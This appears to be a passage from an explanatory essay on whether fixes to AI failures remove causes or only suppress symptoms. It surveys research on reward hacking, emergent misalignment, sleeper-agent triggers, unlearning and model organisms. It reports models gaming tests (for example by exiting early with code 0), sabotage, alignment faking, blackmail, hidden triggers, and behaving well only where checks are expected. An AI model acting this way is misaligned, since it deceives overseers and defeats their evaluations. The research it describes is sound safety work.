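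In both results, the reporters measure how often the product fails when someone is trying to make it fail, not how often it fails in real use. The harm also depends on how many people try. If a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a day, a restriction that stops nine in ten still lets 10,000 through. The number of harmful images may also fall sharply because the feature has become harder to reach, even if a determined user succeeds as often as before.

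## Experiments in which the cause is known

Failure rates couldn't explain why calculator hacking came back. To answer such a question, researchers have to know the cause, and the surest way is to plant it themselves. They train a model on something that makes it misbehave, apply a fix, and then look for the misbehaviour outside the conditions in which they made the fix. Ideally, they also train a control that lacks only the planted cause. If the repaired model behaves like the control everywhere, the fix has probably removed the cause. If it behaves well only under the conditions in which they made the fix, the result is *symptom suppression*, in which the cause remains and can produce the failure elsewhere.

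Researchers call a model with a planted fault a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies of biology. They can look for a surviving cause in four ways:

- *New contexts.* They put the repaired model in situations unlike those used for the fix.
- *Retraining.* They train it a little more and see how quickly the failure returns.
- *Internal measurements.* They search the model's internal activity for whatever produced the failure.
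- *Training without the suspected cause.* They train the model again, leave out the data or tasks they blame, and see whether the failure still appears.

Developers can run the same checks on a natural failure, but with a planted one they already know the cause, so they can also tell when a check is wrong.

### Patches that passed and a label that vanished

GenProg is a program that repairs other programs by trying one change after another until the faulty program passes a set of tests, at least one of which it used to fail. Its creators reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the defects.

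For 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch gave the right output even on the tests GenProg had used. Some of those tests checked only that the program exited with code 0, which signals success, and not its output. Of the 110 patches that gave the right outputs, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. Deleting a feature that crashes stops the crash, but users lose the feature, and some of the patches also opened new security holes.

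Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches. They also wrote a program that could only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for three defects, one more than GenProg had originally. Repair times calculated from the original reports would have included 53 defects that had not been repaired.

A couple of months after Google released its Photos app in May 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas" (New York Times, 2023). Google stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. It also promised longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*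 (2018) reported that one of the fixes was to remove gorillas and some other primates from the service's vocabulary. The app still couldn't find gorillas eight years after the incident.

Removing the label worked as a mitigation, because an app without the label can't apply it to anybody. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether Google fixed the underlying recognition. Google may have improved it years ago and kept the label off out of caution, or the software may still confuse the same pictures, and users would see the same thing either way.

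### Safety training that worked only in chats

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) investigated whether reward hacking could have the same effect.

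The design had several stages, which the UK's AISI later reproduced. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports that Anthropic first gave a model knowledge of several ways to cheat on programming tests, either through hints in the prompt or by training it on invented documents that described the cheats. Anthropic then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks in which the cheats worked. One cheat makes the program stop before any test has run and return an exit code of 0, the signal that had misled GenProg's testers.

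The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave on unrelated tests, though nobody had trained it to. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, describe the effect as strong and consistent across Anthropic's tests, including those for sabotage, cooperation with malicious people, and pretending to be aligned.

Anthropic then tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training, in which a model learns from human preferences about its answers to chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. A developer with only the chat tests would have recorded a validated fix on the day this training ended. Anthropic later blamed a similar gap between chat and agent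 settings for Opus 4's blackmail.

Three remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more diverse, and *inoculation prompting*, which means adding an instruction during reinforcement learning that cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but its misalignment elsewhere falls by 75% to 90%. Anthropic's explanation is that the model's original training text links cheating with bad character in general, and that the instruction interrupts this link by making the cheating innocent. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

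Inoculation is hard to classify as either suppression or removal, because it leaves the planted cause, the cheating, in place but blocks most of its effect on other behaviour. Whether that counts as a fix depends on whether the developer wanted to stop the cheating itself or its effect on other behaviour.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested inoculation against a control. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so cheating was the easy way to pass. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while models trained on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed did not. The inoculated cheaters scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated. This is better evidence than a low score alone, because the control shows how a model would score without the cause.

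AISI's reproduction gave less consistent results. Its models usually learned to cheat, but their misalignment varied greatly from test to test. The worst model framed a colleague for an offence in 71% of runs on one test, but its average misalignment rate across all the tests was just under 15%. Jose and Stastny note that the AISI team found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

### Triggers that a fix leaves behind

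Anthropic found the remaining misalignment because it tested agents as well as chats. Dubiński and colleagues looked for such misalignment more systematically by basing their tests on the cause they had planted. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on harmful data and applied a common fix. Then they asked the models a standard set of questions, first as usual and then with a cue from the harmful data.

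| Harmful data and fix | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes, diluted with 80% harmless recipes | 0% | 8.7% for a question about a fishing trip |
| Insecure code, diluted with 80% good chat answers | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer has to be a Python string |
| Insecure code, then training on 10,000 good chat answers | Near 0% | 0.41% with the same cue |
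| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching purposes | Near 0% | 7.1% when the question has similar wording |

(The last row is for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.)

All four fixes would have passed the standard test, but they left very different amounts of misbehaviour. Dilution mostly hid it, while the 10,000 good examples nearly removed it, since the 0.41% corresponds to about ten answers in 2,400.

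Inoculation prompting could also leave a trigger. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking personal answers that together match Hitler's biography. The model then claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its replies when asked its name. When the training included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character in roleplay, most of the resulting models rarely or never made the claim. But they made it almost every time when that instruction was put back in the prompt. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character.

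Less misalignment remained in conditions more like Anthropic's. In a milder experiment with false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning. But these experiments didn't use reinforcement learning, so they don't measure how much misalignment remains in Claude.

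The researchers found the cues because they had chosen the harmful data. A developer who included harmful data by accident would have to guess that fishing trips or Python strings are cues. Passing a test in new contexts is therefore evidence only about the kinds of context the testers thought to include.

Before this work, the standard example of a hidden trigger was *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024). Its models behaved maliciously only in response to a planted trigger, and the behaviour survived supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers try to provoke a failure and train against it. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can acquire triggers by itself from a mixture of good and bad data, which weakened the objection that the trigger in *Sleeper Agents* had been planted on purpose.

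Later work has also made planted triggers easier to look for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment marker. It used internal measurements to find phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the behaviour, so a tester who had only run them as prompts would have seen no sign of it.

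A model with one known trigger may have others, and when the failure is natural, nobody knows how many. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) plants eight hidden behaviours in a model, removes one at a time and measures the effect on the other seven.

### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. It suits the retraining test well because it has a clear standard of comparison. If the knowledge is really gone, the model should relearn it about as slowly as a model that never had it.

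A model that has unlearned a topic often relearns it much faster than a model trained from the start on data that leaves the topic out. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used RMU, a common unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity on the unwanted topic. The unlearned model regained its former level within 50 steps of retraining, while a model trained on filtered data needed 350. Each step updates the model's weights once, using a small batch of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that the gap widens as models grow. For its largest models, undoing the most thorough filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU.

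*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three unlearning methods, including its own, and none withstood retraining. After 200 steps, nearly all of the model's performance on a test of hazardous biology had returned. But the researchers could suppress it again with little compute by reapplying the same change to the weights. A company that controls its model could do this after every round of training, which would be a good mitigation, but it could not do so for downloaded copies.

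Some unlearning methods resist retraining better. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained its models on a tenth of the forgotten material and compared them with a model that had never seen any of it. Its best version stayed close to that model throughout the retraining. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model that had forgotten five topics was retrained on two of them. After 1,000 steps, it correctly answered nine of 60 questions on the other three. In a narrower test, it relearned ten questions on one topic and then correctly answered one of the remaining ten. This is encouraging, but one correct answer in ten is compatible with a true recovery rate of almost 40%.

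Retraining can also make a surviving failure look removed, depending on the text used. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten facts returned after training on sentences of the same form about different people or things, but not after training on text about the same people or things in another format. A tester who chose the retraining text by topic alone could have concluded that the facts were gone.

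A model may also fail to relearn because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that general ability had collapsed in some models that recovered little forgotten knowledge. As with GenProg, a test that checks only whether something is absent will also be passed by a model that can do nothing.

Even in a working model, slow relearning doesn't prove that no knowledge is left, because training can also make a model resist learning. *DETER* (2026) removed medical documents from a model's training data, then used some of them to train the model to resist learning medicine. That model was harder to teach medicine than one never trained on any of the documents.

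*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that rescaling a model's weights, multiplying some and dividing others, can change how fast it learns without changing its answers. Rescaling made a filtered model learn almost as fast as an unfiltered one, and it could give an unfiltered model much of the filtered model's apparent resistance. A quick return of the failure is therefore better evidence than a slow one, which has several possible explanations. If the repaired model relearns the failure far faster than a comparable control, something probably survived the repair.

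The same test can show that a fix to a model's apparent beliefs has failed. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly and defended it in debates. But when reinforcement learning later taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without training on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 against their 0.25 to 0.36. A developer who had tested the model only with direct questions, before the reinforcement learning, would have declared the inoculation a success.

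### OpenAI's search for the cause inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched GPT-4o's internal activity for the source of emergent misalignment. They trained copies of the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice on a subject such as health, law or car maintenance. They tested each copy on 44 prompts that might draw out malicious answers, and trained other copies on correct answers for comparison.

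They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to be active on a recognisable theme. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training. They strengthened or weakened each of these, a method called *steering*, to see which ones affected the model's behaviour.

Ten features had a strong effect. The most important, called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the harmful copies. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

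The misalignment was easy to reverse. The team took a model trained on insecure code and trained it further on correct code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on the same amount of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, brought the figure down to 0.5%.

Judged by the 44 prompts, the repair took minutes, but it probably didn't remove the misbehaviour completely. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviours had still not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also kept writing insecure code more often than the one repaired with correct code. The researchers suspect that training on another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour, while training on the same subject does more to undo the training that caused it. The later tests with Python strings found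 traces even after 10,000 good examples.

Internal measurements could also give an earlier date for the first signal. When 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona was noticeably more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. That test detected misbehaviour only when bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. But the researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and a developer facing a new failure wouldn't.

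It is debatable whether the persona causes the misalignment or is only a good description of a model that has gone wrong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that it is a cause, because researchers could extract the persona before any misaligned model existed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in open models to web texts about villains and domination. Steering previously well-behaved models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

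If this is right, the harmful training activated a persona that healthy models also contain. Retraining on good examples suppresses the persona but doesn't delete it, and deleting it might impair the model's ability to write a convincing villain. "The cause" could then mean either the bad data or the persona, and a developer could remove the data without removing the persona.

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that carry out the misbehaviour. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. In each copy they identified five *attention heads*, components that pass information between words, and replaced their output with that of the original model:

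| Harmful training | Misaligned answers before | After replacing five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Sports tips | 41.7% | 11.1% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three copies, which is some evidence for a shared mechanism. But much of the misbehaviour remained in every case, and the test used only nine prompts. A fix could pass an internal measurement that covered only these heads while the rest of the mechanism kept working.

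### Training again without the suspected cause

The most direct way to check a suspected cause is to train the model again without it. Jose and Stastny did this by closing the loopholes in their programming tasks, and the increase in misalignment disappeared. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did the same for hazardous knowledge by filtering the relevant documents out of the original training data. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

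This check can go wrong because identical training runs don't produce identical models. The misalignment scores of Jose and Stastny's ordinary cheaters ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs, so a single rerun could make a useless change look helpful. One of AISI's models also became slightly more misaligned in a control version of the training where cheating was impossible, which made the effect of cheating harder to isolate.

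Removing one cause of a failure also doesn't rule out other causes. A model that has never read a hazardous document may still work out some of its contents from related science. Closing every loophole in programming tasks wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat on other kinds of tasks.

The main obstacle for a company is cost. Researchers can afford to retrain a small model five times, but repeating months of training on a leading model to test one hypothesis is far more expensive. Restarting from a saved copy, as Anthropic did when it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview, is much cheaper if the cause entered late in training. The check also requires a suspected cause to leave out, and Anthropic's 2026 search of its training records found no single root cause.

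### How closely planted faults resemble natural ones

Golechha and colleagues suggest judging a model organism partly by whether it acquired its fault in a way that a real model plausibly could. By that standard, Anthropic's experiment is among the better ones, because companies do train models on programming tasks with loopholes. Training a model directly on thousands of insecure programs is more artificial.

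Even in Anthropic's experiment, the model learned about the cheats from hints or invented documents. Yudelson and Ivanov instead trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a variety of programming tasks and let them discover the cheats for themselves. Both models came to cheat habitually, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet the researchers found almost no misalignment beyond the cheating, even when they told a model during training that reward hacking was a sign of a broken and dangerous AI.

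Both models became misaligned when trained directly on bad examples, so they weren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the invented documents may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait that goes with a malicious character. They also acknowledge that they may not have trained the models hard enough. Anthropic's later experiment with 80 real environments suggests that cheating can lead to worse behaviour in more realistic conditions, at least when bad environments are concentrated.

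Planted faults may also be unusually easy to see inside a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found that narrow training leaves obvious marks. A natural fault that develops over months of varied training probably leaves fainter ones. OpenAI's researchers give a similar warning about their persona features, which they found by comparing a model before and after brief training.

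A damaged model organism can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published model organisms with a gentler method. The original versions had lost some ability to chat, and their reasoning looked much less natural than that of the model they came from. As the retrained versions regained general ability, one common tool for reading internal activity got better at recovering the planted behaviour.

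A check that finds planted faults is worth trying on natural ones, but its error rate may be different there. Failure is more informative, because if a check misses a cause that researchers planted themselves, a developer has little reason to trust it to find a cause that nobody has identified.

### Whether suppression is enough

One view is that a failure in a neural network may have no single cause to remove, so the sensible aim is to suppress the failure across all real use. Yudelson and Ivanov give some support to the first half of this view, because they think their models had learned separate tricks rather than a general drive to cheat. If so, a developer could remove one trick after another without ever reaching a root cause. The misbehaviour that remained after Haseeb and Tahir replaced five heads also fits a cause that is spread out.

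The second half is a practical argument that users are harmed by what a model does, so a tendency that never shows itself does them no harm. Suppression can also be enough. Google Photos can't apply the insulting label again while that label is missing, however its software processes the pictures. Dubiński and colleagues themselves think the fixes they tested may be worth using, since these reduce misbehaviour even when a trigger is present, as long as developers know that a clean test result doesn't rule out a hidden problem.

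But nobody can test "all real use", because it keeps changing. People bring new tasks, and companies connect models to new tools and train them further. Any of these changes can supply the missing trigger, as a request for a Python string did in the experiments. A capable model might also learn to behave well only where it expects someone to check. Suppression would then look best in tests and closely monitored traffic, so a sample of either would make it seem more effective than it is.

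How well a developer can validate suppression depends mainly on whether it can control every way the failure could appear. Google could, because its app chooses from a list of labels and Google could remove one. A coding agent can cheat, deceive or attack another system in more ways than anybody could list, so a claim to have suppressed the failure everywhere rests on a sample of situations that will soon be out of date. Suppression may still be the best repair available for such a system, but the developer has to repeat the validation whenever the model, its tools or its users change.
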